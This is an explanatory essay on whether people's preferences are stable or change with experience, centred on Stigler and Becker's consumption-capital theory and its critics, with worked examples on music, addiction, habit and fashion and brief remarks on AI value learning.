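# Whether people have stable true preferences or preferences that change with experience

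## What "true preferences" could mean

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee, or a job near home above a better-paid job far away. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy and how they spend their time. Philosophers use them to say what it means for a life to go well for the person living it. Both uses are easiest if the ranking stays the same, but people's choices plainly change as they grow up, learn and try new things. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that tastes stay fixed while prices, incomes and skills change. Their critics answer that experience changes what people want. The dispute also matters to researchers who hope to build AI systems that learn what people value, because such a system needs a target.

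A person's "true preferences" are often said to be the ranking behind her imperfect choices. The phrase has at least three meanings, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person.

### Preferences, tastes and utility functions

Economists usually require a preference ranking to be complete and transitive. Complete means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or ranks them equally. Transitive means that someone who ranks olives above crackers and crackers above celery also ranks olives above celery. If a ranking of a short list of options meets both conditions, we can give each option a number so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. These numbers are a utility function. For the snacks, 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 100, 7 and 1, since only the order matters. The numbers need not measure pleasure. The economist John Harsanyi remarks in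 *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that economists could restate their whole subject in terms of preferences without mentioning utility, though this would be less convenient.

Many preferences depend on beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well switch brands, though she still wants healthy teeth just as much. Her preference among toothpastes has then changed without a change in her taste, meaning the part of a preference that remains when we hold beliefs, prices, income and skills fixed.

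Nobody can observe a person's ranking of options directly, so economists commonly infer it from her choices, a method called revealed preference. On the simplest rule, X counts as at least as good as Y if she ever picks X from a set that also contains Y. The rule comes with a consistency condition: if she picks X over Y on one occasion, she must not pick Y over X on another. A person can violate this condition just by being polite. Suppose a dinner guest takes nothing when her host offers the last apple in the bowl, but takes the apple when the bowl also holds an orange. She preferred taking nothing to taking the apple in the first case, and did the reverse in the second. An economist can remove the inconsistency by describing the rejected option as "taking the last piece of fruit", but then the ranking depends on how the economist defines the options, not on her choices alone.

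*Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016), a survey of how economists handle unstable preferences, draws on the philosopher Daniel Hausman to describe further limits of inferring preferences from choices. The method assumes that the chooser saw everything relevant about the options and that the setting did not sway her. It also cannot show what she prefers among options she never gets to choose between.

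Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, statements or feedback and acts on the result. Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, described its most demanding form, in which the system takes in human behaviour and produces an explicit utility function, which it then maximises. A system with the right utility function could serve people better than they serve themselves, whereas one that imitates them can at best match them. To find that function, the system needs a model of the mistakes people make, or it will treat every mistake as a preference. It could also work with several possible functions. *Value Learning* (2024), a reference page on the forum LessWrong, quotes a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey for an agent that keeps a pool of candidate utility functions, gives each a probability based on what it has observed, and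 acts on the weighted average. This still leaves open what would make one of the candidates correct.

### Hidden, informed and endorsed rankings

One answer is that a person's true preference is a settled but hidden ranking, which her choices reflect imperfectly because she is tired or misreads the menu. With enough observations, these errors should cancel out, unless they all lean the same way. Compulsions can cause errors that do. Harsanyi mentions neurotics who wash their hands very often, under a compulsion that he takes to be contrary to their true preferences. Averaging such a person's choices over a year would make the compulsion look like a strong preference for hand washing.

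Another answer is that a person's true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew more. Harsanyi defines informed preferences as those a person would hold if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment, but B would do nothing for him and he needs A. Even if Ron consistently asked for B, with no noise in his choices, his informed preference would still be for A. Harsanyi thinks that welfare economics and ethics should build on informed preferences because actual ones may be badly mistaken. But nobody can observe informed preferences, which he calls theoretical constructs, and the Stanford entry notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out someone's idealised preferences from her actual preferences and circumstances.

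A person's true preferences could also be the ranking she endorses when she reflects on her own wants. Philosophers call preferences about one's own preferences second-order preferences. An addict, for example, may prefer not to prefer smoking. Harsanyi describes Jack, a heavy smoker who concludes after much soul-searching that the pleasure is not worth the risk, but keeps smoking. Jack's desire to smoke is the more effective one and perhaps the more intense, but Harsanyi counts quitting as his genuine preference because he has sought medical help. More information would not obviously help Jack, who already knows the risks. Harsanyi classes considered judgements like this one as informed preferences, but the two are worth separating because endorsement and information can also conflict. Ron, for example, presumably endorses his demand for B wholeheartedly.

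An everyday example shows how much the three rankings can differ. Nora hated olives at ten and loves them at thirty. As a child she refused them at every meal for years, too consistently for this to be noise, so her hidden ranking at ten put crackers above olives. If she had known everything relevant, including that a few dozen tastings would bring her decades of pleasure, she might have asked for olives that evening while still disliking them. In that case, her informed ranking put eating the olives first. But if she was proud of hating her father's favourite food and didn't want to start liking it, her endorsed ranking put crackers first. Had she instead envied the cousins who ate olives by the handful, her endorsed ranking would have put olives first, with no difference in her palate or her knowledge. At thirty she may love olives and be pleased that she does, but if she has high blood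 pressure that no doctor has noticed, her informed ranking could put unsalted almonds first.

None of this settles whether Nora's preferences at ten or at thirty should count. Harsanyi avoids the question by using only a person's present preferences, actual or informed, which gives a different answer at each age, each right for its time. That is enough for a parent planning one supper, but not for someone planning twenty years ahead on her behalf.

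### Why a choice changes

How to interpret Nora's change of mind about olives depends on what caused it. "True preferences" has six main candidate meanings, and each gives a human or machine learner a different target.

| What changed | How it would go for Nora | What to aim at |
|---|---|---|
| Prices or skills | Good olives used to be too dear, or she had not learned how to serve and savour them; she wanted the same things from food all along | The fixed taste, combined with her present prices and skills |
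| Beliefs | At ten she thought olives were spoiled grapes | Her ranking with the false belief corrected |
| Knowledge of her own taste | She would have liked good olives at ten, but had tried only one, and it was a bad one | The taste that enough sampling would bring to light |
| The situation in which she chose | She has no standing view of olives and makes one up when the waiter comes | No ranking exists beforehand, so someone must decide which situation counts |
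| Her taste | Same olives, same facts, same money; she now wants a flavour that she used to want to avoid | A taste with a date on it, so someone must decide which date counts |
| Nothing (noise) | She reached for the wrong bowl | The ranking that remains after one removes the errors |

Three of these explanations have names in the literature. A discovered preference is a taste that a person has before she knows of it and that she learns about by trying things. A constructed preference is a ranking that she makes up at the moment of choice from cues in the situation. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom the Stanford entry quotes, had a stronger version of construction, in which reasons do not come with weights attached and deciding partly consists of assigning them. A genuine preference change is a change in what the person wants for its own sake that does not come from better information,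 changed constraints or noise.

Noise is an unlikely explanation for Nora's years of refusals followed by years of empty jars, but her record does much less to separate the other explanations. As Jacobs points out, an economist can fit any sequence of choices to stable preferences after the fact, so long as the assumed preferences are complex enough. The economist looks for something else that changed over the same period and adds it to the utility function, or, if nothing turns up, supposes that the relevant factor was unobservable. Often this is reasonable. Nobody thinks a woman's tastes have changed because she buys boots in January and ice cream in July, even if her income and the prices stayed the same. But the method works equally well when tastes really have changed, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

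Statistical tests face a related problem. If someone's choices contradict each other, either her preferences changed or she chose inconsistently, and a test for one has to assume the other didn't happen. Jacobs reports that studies of consumption over many years have rarely found contradictions. This supports stable preferences less than it seems to, because incomes mostly rose in these records, and a household that buys something it couldn't afford the year before isn't contradicting its earlier choices. When studies did find contradictions, they covered enough time that a change in tastes could explain them. Laboratory experiments avoid both problems and have found substantial rates of contradictory choices. Tastes have little time to change during an experiment, so these results suggest that people's choices are noisy or that people construct their rankings as they go.

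Asking people can't reliably show whether their preferences have changed, because they may absorb new information without noticing and be unable to tell whether they have learned something or come to want something else. Jacobs also describes how a person who likes to think of herself as consistent may attribute a real change of preference to changed circumstances.

Steady behaviour can also hide a change in preferences. Harsanyi describes an engineering student who takes up mathematics because engineers need it and comes to find it interesting for its own sake. His studying looks the same throughout, so an observer would notice the change only if his engineering career fell through and he carried on with mathematics anyway.

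### Stable over time, alike between people

Stigler and Becker proposed to treat tastes as "stable over time and similar among people". These are separate claims, and either could be true without the other. If Nora and her brother were born with different tastes in food and kept them for life, their tastes would be stable but not similar. If everyone preferred sweets in childhood and olives and black coffee by middle age, people of the same age could have similar tastes even though those tastes changed over time.

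The two claims also support different inferences. If Nora's tastes are stable, a learner can pool her choices at ten and at thirty as evidence about the same tastes. If tastes are alike between people, her brother's choices are also evidence about her tastes.

The evidence may support the claim that preferences are stable over time more than the claim that they are similar between people. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: An Experimental Investigation*, studied a randomised programme that changed people's opportunities, and measured participants' attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence. At any one time, participants differed considerably. Over time, their risk-taking and competitiveness fitted Stigler and Becker's model, in which behaviour varies with a person's circumstances while tastes stay the same, but their confidence seemed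 to depend on past experience. Stability therefore did better than similarity, at least on two of the three measures. A defender of similarity could reply that people with the same tastes but different histories would also behave differently in such tasks.

Whether people want the same things depends on how specifically we describe what they want. Harsanyi thought that people have much the same basic desires, including health, security, friendship, knowledge and worthwhile accomplishment, though these desires vary considerably in strength. He also thought that people's preferences, even informed ones, often differ widely, since they want different jobs and divide their time differently between work and family. Both observations seem right. People may share a desire for health and friendship, but knowing that doesn't help decide what to cook for them.

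For learning a single person's values, stability is the more pressing of the two claims. In Shah's thought experiment, the learner has unlimited data and can even place someone in any simulated situation, with false memories of how she got there, and watch what she does. A reader objected that different life experiences would make her a different person with different values. Shah answered that anyone who believes this has good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is "doomed". Experience may change only what people know, can afford and can do, while their tastes stay the same, or it may change the tastes themselves. If it changes the tastes, anyone who wants to learn what a person values has to find a different target or say which of her changing tastes should count.

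## Stigler and Becker's argument that tastes are stable and shared

When two people with equal incomes faced the same prices, and one bought opera tickets while the other bought beer, economists used to say that their tastes differed and leave the rest to psychologists. Stigler and Becker thought economists were giving up too early. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They argued that an economist who sees people behave differently should therefore keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes. This approach works only if prices include much more than the money a seller charges.

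### What people make with the things they buy

In Stigler and Becker's theory, households have tastes for what they make with the goods they buy, rather than for the goods themselves, as in the older theory. For example, someone who buys eggs and spends twenty minutes cooking them wants a good supper. Stigler and Becker call the things households make "commodities", though they are not sold in shops. Formally, the household maximises a utility function U(Z₁, ..., Zₘ), where each Z is a commodity that it produces from market goods, its own time, its skills and other inputs.

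Every commodity has a shadow price, which is the time and money a household needs to produce one more unit. Two people can pay the same for eggs and face very different shadow prices for supper. A practised cook can make a good omelette in twenty minutes, while a beginner may need an hour and more eggs. A lawyer who bills by the hour gives up more than either of them if she spends an afternoon making a stew, because she could have billed for that time. A household's shadow prices can therefore change a great deal even when shop prices stay the same, and this can completely change what it buys without any change in its utility function.

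### How a taste for music seems to grow

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that people who hear more good music tend to want more of it. He attributed this to a change in the listener, so he did not consider it an exception to the rule that each extra unit of a good brings less additional satisfaction. Stigler and Becker sought to explain the same pattern without assuming that tastes change.

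Stigler and Becker write a music listener's utility as U(M, Z), where M is the music appreciation she produces and Z is everything else. She produces M from the time she spends on music and from her music capital S, which consists of training and past exposure. S is an example of consumption capital, their name for skill and experience that alter what a person gets out of a good. An hour of listening yields more appreciation to someone with more music capital. Because listening also adds to that capital, it gives her some appreciation now and increases what she gets from later listening.

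The shadow price of appreciation is

π = w/MP − A

where w is her wage, which measures what an hour costs her, and MP is the extra appreciation that one more hour produces. A is the value of the time that today's appreciation will save her later by adding to her capital. As her capital grows, MP rises and w/MP falls. Stigler and Becker expect this to outweigh changes in A when she is young, so appreciation becomes cheaper and she consumes more of it.

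Suppose her utility is 2a√M plus the money she has left, where a measures how much she likes music. Let a = 40, let an hour cost 20, and let appreciation, M, equal hours times S. If we ignore the future value of capital, A is zero and one more unit of appreciation costs her 20/S. That unit is worth a/√M to her, so she listens until a/√M = 20/S, which gives M = (aS/20)².

| Music capital S | Price of a unit of appreciation | Appreciation M | Hours of listening |
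|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 8 |

She listens for twice as long when her capital doubles, though a was 40 throughout.

An observer couldn't tell this from her hours alone, because raising a from 40 to about 57 while holding S at 1 would also take her from four hours to eight. The observer would need separate evidence about her capital, such as whether she could now follow a fugue that used to confuse her.

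Whether we say that the listener's tastes changed also depends on which function we call her tastes. *Accounting for Tastes* (Becker, 1996) distinguishes personal capital, built up by past experience, from social capital, which reflects other people's influence. As Elias Khalil explains in the encyclopedia entry *Tastes*, Becker let a "subutility function" change with habit while an "extended utility function" stayed the same. In our example, the listener's subutility function for h hours is 80√h at first and about 113√h later, and the extended function 80√(S × h) covers both. For a given level of skill, her taste is the same at both dates, but her preferences among ways of spending an evening have changed.

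Including A again gives beginners more reason to listen. If each unit of appreciation today saved the listener time worth 5 in later years, its price at S = 1 would be 15 instead of 20, and she would listen for about seven hours instead of four. Some of that time is an investment, and the return shrinks as she gets older because she has fewer years left to use her skill. Her capital may also depreciate. Stigler and Becker conclude that music may attract people more strongly when they are younger.

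More capital does not always lead to more hours of listening. In the example, a one per cent fall in the price of appreciation raises the amount she wants by about two per cent, so her demand is elastic, meaning that quantity changes proportionally more than price. If her utility were instead money minus 320/M, she would still listen for four hours at S = 1, but for only two at S = 4, because those two hours would already give her twice as much appreciation as before. Stigler and Becker conclude that the time people spend on music is more likely to grow with exposure if their demand for appreciation is elastic, a result they expect to surprise readers.

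The same idea explains differences between people. If education makes it easier to build music capital, educated people with the same tastes as everyone else will consume more "good" music, which Stigler and Becker define as music that educated people like.

### Heroin and the falling supply of euphoria

Past consumption can also use capital up. Stigler and Becker call an addiction beneficial if consumption adds to the capital available later and harmful if consumption reduces it. The labels describe only this effect, not whether the addiction hurts other people or whether the addict is unwise to consume.

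In Stigler and Becker's example, a person uses heroin to produce euphoria, and each use reduces her "euphoric capital", which is her ability to produce euphoria in the future. This future loss adds to the shadow price of euphoria today. As she keeps using heroin, that price rises and she consumes less euphoria, but she may take more heroin because each unit of euphoria requires more of it.

Suppose a heroin user pays 20 per dose, her euphoria M equals doses times her capital S, and her utility is money minus 320/M. For simplicity, assume she ignores the effect on her future. When S is 1, she takes four doses and gets four units of euphoria. When S falls to a quarter, a unit of euphoria costs 80, and she takes eight doses to get two units. Her preference for euphoria has not changed, and she gets half as much of it, but someone who measured her desire by her doses would conclude that she wanted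 heroin twice as much. With the music lover's original utility function, the same loss of capital would have reduced her use from four doses to one.

Stigler and Becker argue that because the heroin user's demand for euphoria is insensitive to price, she makes up for lost capital with more heroin, and we call the result addiction. This reverses the usual view that addiction makes addicts insensitive to price. They therefore conclude that taxes on harmful addictions mostly take money from addicts, whereas taxes on beneficial ones mostly reduce consumption. If the price of a dose doubled, our user with depleted capital would cut back from eight doses to about 5.7 and spend about 226 instead of 160. If the cost of an hour doubled for the music lover with S = 1, she would cut back from four hours to one.

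Stigler and Becker also say that a user who accurately foresaw the consequences would be worse off if someone stopped her from using heroin. That follows from their model, but it depends heavily on the assumption that her foresight is accurate. Becker later developed this idea into the theory of rational addiction, which has its own critics.

### Habit, advertising and fashion

Stigler and Becker then apply the same approach to three other kinds of behaviour that people often explain by tastes.

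John Stuart Mill thought that custom and inherited maxims could govern people's conduct even against their interests. Stigler and Becker argue instead that habits save the cost of making decisions. Suppose a shopper could compare prices before every purchase but returns to the same shop instead. If a search costs C, the item costs p just after a search, and the price she pays rises by a fraction δ with each purchase, she spends least by searching about once every √(2C/(δp)) purchases. With C = 10, p = 5 and δ = 0.01, that is once every 20 purchases. Her habit saves her money, because each purchase then costs about 6 on average, including its share of the search, while searching every time would cost at least 15 per purchase.

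The same reasoning explains why old people often change less than young people when their circumstances change permanently. A sixty-year-old farmer who moves to the city has decades of knowledge that no longer helps him and few years in which to benefit from learning something new. His granddaughter has less knowledge to lose and more years to use what she learns. Their preferences could be identical, so we needn't assume that young people are more easily attracted to new things.

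Stigler and Becker argued that advertising changes what a buyer thinks she will get from a product. They were arguing against John Kenneth Galbraith, who held that advertising's central function was to create new wants. If a buyer wants prestige and believes that a scarf costing 30 will give her two units of it, each unit costs her 15. An advertisement that persuades her that the scarf gives three units lowers the price per unit to 10, and she may buy the scarf without wanting prestige any more than she did before.

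In Stigler and Becker's theory, unlike the older one, firms may gain by advertising even in very competitive markets. The older theory holds that firms under perfect competition gain nothing by it, since buyers already know that their products are the same. Stigler and Becker think that a jeweller may compete with sellers of furs, large cars and elaborate parties, since they all supply prestige. If she convinces buyers that her brooches supply more of it, she can charge more for them, and stiffer competition may give her more reason to advertise. This result depends on their assumption that firms in very competitive markets can still make their own products stand out.

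People with stable tastes can still be manipulated in this model. Stigler and Becker allow the knowledge that advertising produces to be "real or fancied", and a false claim lowers the perceived price just as a true one does. A buyer whose taste for prestige has not changed may therefore buy a scarf because an advertisement wrongly convinced her that it would impress people.

Fashion seems even harder to explain with stable tastes, since people no longer buy goods that were once fashionable, such as bustles. Stigler and Becker argue that people who follow fashion want social distinction, and that the goods that provide it keep changing. They write a person's distinction as R = D + h, where D comes from her social environment and h from her own efforts. When her neighbours buy this year's coats, they gain distinction partly at her expense. Her D falls, and she buys a coat to make up for it.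 She can feel forced to follow the new fashion even though she doesn't like coats any more than before.

The equation also suggests why fashion is a luxury. Suppose someone has 10 units of distinction, 6 from her surroundings and 4 from her own efforts. If she gets richer and wants 10 per cent more distinction, she needs one more unit. If her surroundings don't change, she has to supply that unit herself, so her own efforts rise by 25 per cent, from 4 units to 5. Stigler and Becker therefore expect people in rich countries to care more about fashion than people in poor ones, even if tastes are the same in both. They also expect fashion to concentrate on visible things that wear out fairly soon, such as clothes, rather than on things like car pistons.

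### A claim to judge by its results

Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis the way one proves a theorem, since it is about how the world actually is. They want economists to compare it with its rival and keep whichever explains more. They call the four cases above a "proof by accomplishment", and admit that it is easy to think of things their approach could not yet explain, such as why so few Jews were farmers. Their late friend Reuben Kessel had suggested that people often driven from their homes by persecution would invest in skills they could carry with them rather than in land. Kessel's answer shows the method at its best because it replaces a supposed taste for city life with a reason that one could check against the history of other persecuted groups.

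Stigler and Becker present a stronger and a weaker version of their thesis without separating them. The stronger is a claim about people, that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". The weaker is advice to economists. They describe their central task as showing that one may *usefully treat* tastes as stable and similar. This advice could be good even if the claim about people were false, just as a doctor may do well to look for an infection before attributing symptoms to anxiety, even though anxiety is sometimes the cause. But only the claim about people helps someone who wants to know what a particular person values.

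The paper offers no new data for either version, but it derives predictions, some of which researchers could test. For example, Stigler and Becker point out that an independent estimate of how sensitive demand is to price could be used to tell harmful addictions from beneficial ones. But Marina Bianchi (2020), in a chapter titled *George Stigler*, concludes that the paper shows the flexibility of rational choice theory more than it enriches our understanding of human choice.

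Stigler and Becker spend more time arguing that tastes are stable than that people share them. All four of their cases concern apparent changes in taste. They mostly assert that no one has explained any significant behaviour by assuming that people's tastes differ, and they say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. This leaves a large gap in their argument, because consumption capital can explain why a drinker keeps drinking and a listener keeps listening, but if both started with the same tastes, something else has to explain why they started on different things.

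Khalil would nonetheless keep the assumption that different people have similar tastes, at least as a first approximation, and drop the assumption that one person's tastes stay fixed over time. He asks why the stigma on unmarried couples living together faded in North America and western Europe. Saying that people there became more enlightened doesn't explain why people elsewhere did not. He would look first to contraception, welfare states and women's paid work, all of which made cohabitation less risky. His argument is a good reason to look for changed circumstances before changed values, but it doesn't rule out that values changed too, perhaps because circumstances did.

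Stigler and Becker note that their assumption of stable tastes, applied consistently, rules out time preference. Many economists assume that people have this preference, meaning that they care less about a pleasure simply because it lies in the future. Such people would want next year's concert more and more as the date approached, which cannot happen if tastes are stable. Stigler and Becker also say they know of no significant behaviour that time preference has helped to explain.

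### Whether tastes develop toward an ideal

One could read the music example more strongly, as showing that tastes develop toward an ideal that all people share. The listener starts out ignorant, gains experience and ends up enjoying fugues, and perhaps everyone would do so with enough practice.

Stigler and Becker do not claim that tastes develop toward an ideal. Taken literally, that claim contradicts their view that the listener's taste was the same all along. The closest their paper comes to it is a quotation from the sociologist Herbert Blumer, who wrote that tastes usually develop from "an initial state of vagueness to a state of refinement and stability". They quote Blumer as a typical example of the view that fashion reflects changing tastes, and then offer their account of distinction instead. Blumer also wrote that tastes may decay once they have formed, so he did not describe steady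 progress either.

Stigler's other essays offer little more support. His lectures *Economics or Ethics?* (Stigler, 1980) discuss his former teacher Frank Knight, who had argued that an economic system shapes people's wants, so we can't defend it by saying that it satisfies them efficiently. Stigler replied that Knight did not have "even a cupful of supporting evidence" for such sweeping judgements. The complaint is fair, though it applies about as well to the claim that tastes stay fixed. Knight had also remarked that nobody thinks a bottle of old wine is ethically worth as much as a barrel of flour. Stigler said that he did, if it was a good year for claret. This was partly a joke, but it fits his general reluctance to judge people's wants by an outside standard.

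Stigler did think that people improve in one way. In the same lectures he describes man as "eternally a utility-maximizer" who makes mistakes and learns to correct them. He means miscalculations and gaps in information, so people get better at reaching their ends, but he does not say that the ends improve. He also quotes Adam Smith's view that commerce makes people more honest. Smith reasoned that a dealer who makes twenty contracts a day would lose more from a reputation for cheating than he could gain by cheating. Stigler says he doesn't know whether traders behave more honestly. Even if they do, Smith's explanation requires only a change in incentives, not in tastes.

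A metaphor credited to Stigler fits this argument. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020) reproduces a passage defending markets against the charge that they cater to crass tastes. The writer borrows Stigler's remark that this charge is like blaming the waiter for obesity. A waiter brings what diners order and isn't expected to improve their tastes.

Stigler came closest to a claim about human improvement in lectures he published in 1949. Brad DeLong (2021), in *Hoisted from the Archives*, quotes him as saying that the classical economists valued the struggle for higher incomes because people learned independence and self-discipline from it and "became better men". DeLong thinks that Stigler held this view himself and was wrong to attribute it to the classical economists. He may be right on both counts, but the passage is about character, and someone can become more self-disciplined without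 coming to share anyone else's taste in music or anything else.

Deriving a shared ideal from the 1977 paper would require three more assumptions. The first is that consumption capital only grows. In the paper it can also shrink, as it does for the heroin user and may do for an ageing listener.

The second is that the growth is for the better. More capital leaves the music lover better off by her own standards. In the worked example, her gain from music, after subtracting the value of her time, rises from 80 to 160. But the model would treat a pickpocket's growing pleasure in his craft the same way. Russell Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, builds a similar model in which virtue itself is a form of human capital, a tool rather than a taste. This capital is good by definition, but its goodness comes from our idea of virtue, not from the economics.

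The third assumption is that capital develops the same way in everyone. Suppose two sisters have the same utility function, in which jazz and opera each contribute as music did in the worked example. One grew up near a jazz club and has a capital of 2 for jazz and 1 for opera, and the other has the reverse. The first will listen to eight hours of jazz and four of opera, and her sister will do the reverse. If more listening builds more capital, the gap between them will widen every year. The sisters share a taste in Stigler and Becker's sense, but experience still makes their preferences diverge. Philosophers have offered other reasons to expect people to converge on one ideal, but the 1977 paper does not contain them.

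## Objections to explaining change without changing tastes

Suppose a music lover's listening doubles, and we say her taste stayed the same. This claim is informative only if her taste could have changed instead, and if that change would have made some difference. Otherwise, we could call her taste stable no matter what she did.

### The same hours from a changed taste

In the earlier example, doubling the listener's music capital S took her from four hours to eight. Raising a, her liking for music, from 40 to about 56.6 would have done the same, and the two changes have the same effect at every wage. If we leave capital out, one more hour is worth a/√h to her after h hours. She stops when that equals her wage w, so h = a²/w², which is 3200/w² when a is about 56.6.

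In the version with capital, she listens for a²S/w² hours, which is also 3200/w² when a is 40 and S is 2. In both versions she listens for eight hours at a wage of 20 and two hours at a wage of 40. We can't distinguish the versions by changing her wage or by observing any other choice between music and money, because 80√(2h) and 113√h are the same function. We can infer from her choices only that a²S equals 3,200. An S of 1.5 and an a of about 46 would fit just as well.

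Critics can argue that two explanations differ only in wording if they predict the same choices. Growing capital and growing taste predict the same choices, so on this view the claim that a listener's taste was stable is only a way of talking. Stigler and Becker come close to granting that the predictions are the same when they remark that one could also describe their listener as getting more marginal utility from her time as her capital grows, "even though tastes were unchanged". Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, calls Becker's theory a rearrangement of the conventional one, since Becker admits that the conventional theory can be derived from his.

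The wording matters a great deal when someone asks whether the listener is better off. Her surplus is what listening is worth to her minus the value of her time.

| Standard | Surplus before (4 hours) | Surplus after (8 hours) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed taste, capital doubled | 80 | 160 | +80 |
| Taste changed, judged by the old taste | 80 | 66 | −14 |
| Taste changed, judged by the new taste | 146 | 160 | +14 |

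The gain is 80 only if her taste was fixed. If it changed, the extra hours were a waste of time judged by her old taste and a small improvement judged by her new one.

The best reply is that two explanations can differ in more than wording even if they predict the same choices. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, treat preferences as mental states that cause choices. On that view, a person's taste either changed or it didn't, even if we can't tell which from their choices. Economists who regard preferences as shorthand for behaviour, as many do, cannot give this reply. Anyone who does give it needs evidence that the mental state is stable.

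Even a test showing that she follows fugues better than before wouldn't show which version is right, since people who come to love music also practise more. In a better test, researchers would teach a random group of beginners to follow a fugue, so that the gain in skill came from the lessons rather than from a love of music. If the lessons alone brought them up to eight hours, capital would be enough to explain the change. If another group heard a lot of music, learned nothing a test could detect and still wanted more of it, a change of taste would be more likely.

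Her choices before the change would also help. With a fixed taste, she would pay up to 80 for lessons that doubled her capital. If she expected the lessons only to alter her taste, and judged the result by her present taste, she would pay up to 14 to avoid them. This test assumes that she can foresee the effect and judges it by her present taste, but people may do neither.

### Whether tastes differ measurably

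The economist Tyler Cowen challenged both halves of Stigler and Becker's thesis in a 1989 critique titled *Are All Tastes Constant and Identical?* The claim that tastes are identical across people is harder to defend than the claim that they are constant. Coriander tastes fresh to most people and soapy to some, partly for genetic reasons, and two people can disagree about it at the first bite, before either has any experience with it. A defender of identical tastes can say that both people want a pleasant meal and that one of them is worse at producing it from coriander. This keeps their utility functions the same by moving the difference into their production functions, where it has exactly the same effect as a difference in taste.

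Economists commonly object that differences in taste can explain any behaviour and therefore explain none. Caplan (2003), in *Stigler–Becker versus Myers–Briggs*, answers that the objection holds only if the behaviour we want to explain is our only evidence about people's tastes. He thinks personality research supplies other evidence. Psychologists now mostly describe personality by five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to negative emotions such as anger and anxiety).

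As Eric Rasmusen reports in *Notes on Caplan (2003) on Personality Tests and the Five-Factor Model* (2004), conscientiousness predicts job performance better than the other four traits, and criminals tend to score low on both conscientiousness and agreeableness. People who score high on openness often work in the arts or pure science, and less often in business or the police. The traits may also help explain an old puzzle in economics, why employers pay more for degrees with no obvious connection to the job. A short test could show intelligence as well as a degree does, but it can't easily show that someone will do tedious work on time for three years.

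Defenders of similar tastes can reply that a personality score measures more than taste. A clerk may score high on conscientiousness because she likes order, because concentration comes easily to her, or because she grew up where effort paid off. In Stigler and Becker's terms, only the first is a taste, while the second is a low shadow price and the third is a belief. The reply is reasonable, but defenders who make it must then find out which explanation applies. Caplan's standard applies equally to consumption capital, which can also explain anything if nobody measures it separately.

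Caplan's evidence is much less troublesome for the claim that tastes are stable over time. According to Rasmusen, personality changes little after about thirty, whether people rate themselves or are rated by their spouses and peers. People's current scores are also closer to their actual earlier scores than to their memories of those scores, so some people who feel they have changed may be wrong. If personality even partly reflects taste, these findings are consistent with adults having fairly stable tastes that differ from person to person.

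### Wanting better wants

Stigler's teacher Frank Knight thought economists misdescribe people when they treat life as the satisfaction of given wants. The economist Michael McPherson (1984) quotes Knight's suggestion that an ordinary person really wants "more and better wants". McPherson adds that a theory that gives each person one stable preference ranking cannot easily account for a dieter's struggle in front of the refrigerator, or for people's ability to judge their own wants.

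The music listener might know that, by her taste before the change, the change would leave her worse off by 14, and still sign up for the course because she thinks a person who loves music has a better life. Stigler and Becker's listener invests in something that benefits her by her present standard, but this listener has begun to doubt that standard. If people do this, a theory in which they only satisfy fixed tastes is wrong about some of their choices.

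An economist could answer that wanting to be a music lover is one more want and add it to the utility function, as Stigler and Becker did with social distinction. Cserne (2019) points out in *The Uneasy Case for Parsimony in (Law and) Economics* that economists have long done this, for instance by assigning utility to following a moral norm. He has little doubt that they can model all tastes and values with stable preferences if they can choose how to define preferences and constraints. The same freedom caused the relabelling problem. If the listener enrols, the economist says that she wanted to become a music lover, and if she stays at home, the economist says that she didn't want to.

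The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Cserne quotes, doubts that people can make choices in order to acquire a preference, at least when the preference concerns time. He argues that anyone who wants to be moved by long-term concerns is already moved by them. This may be true of patience, but the argument doesn't apply to music. Someone can sincerely want to love fugues and be bored by every fugue she hears. Cserne would allow preferences about preferences, or model a person as several selves, with a higher one setting rules for a lower one. Either approach lets economists express Knight's point, but requires them to give up the single ranking that made stable tastes so convenient.

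Knight wrote that a science needs a subject matter that will "stay put", and that economics had therefore treated desires as stable enough to count as causes. But he thought that if life were only the satisfaction of such desires, there would be no room for an ethics separate from economics. He also thought that a person's history matters so much that by adulthood she is a unique collection of attitudes and has to be treated as an individual. Stigler and Becker would reduce that history to a quantity of capital.

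Knight died in 1972, before Stigler and Becker published their 1977 paper. Ross Emmett (2006) wrote a reply for him, *De gustibus est disputandum*, openly imitating the acerbic reviews that Knight published in the 1920s and 1930s. Emmett's notes trace many of the reply's claims to Knight's own writing, so it is a fair guide to Knight's philosophy, but Emmett had to reconstruct what he would have said about consumption capital. The title, which means that tastes should be disputed, reverses Stigler and Becker's. Knight had suggested the same reversal in a 1934 letter to the economist Lionel Robbins. He was inclined to think that people can discuss only value judgements, because a disagreement about a fact is really about how good the evidence is, which is also a value judgement. If he was right, a person can have reasons for changing her tastes, and an argument about music might change what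 she wants to hear as well as what she believes about it.

James Buchanan, who studied under Knight at Chicago, held a related view. In his 1979 essay *Natural and Artifactual Man*, he argued that people want liberty so that they can become the people they want to become, though they don't yet know who that will be. Stigler and Becker could describe this as uncertainty about which investments will bring the most benefit. That description fits a student choosing between law and medicine for the income, but it fits less well if she expects each career to change what she counts as a benefit.

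None of this shows that the music listener's taste changed. Knight and Buchanan give a reason to think that people sometimes set out to change their tastes, but the hours she spent listening don't show whether she did.

### Three models of a changed mind

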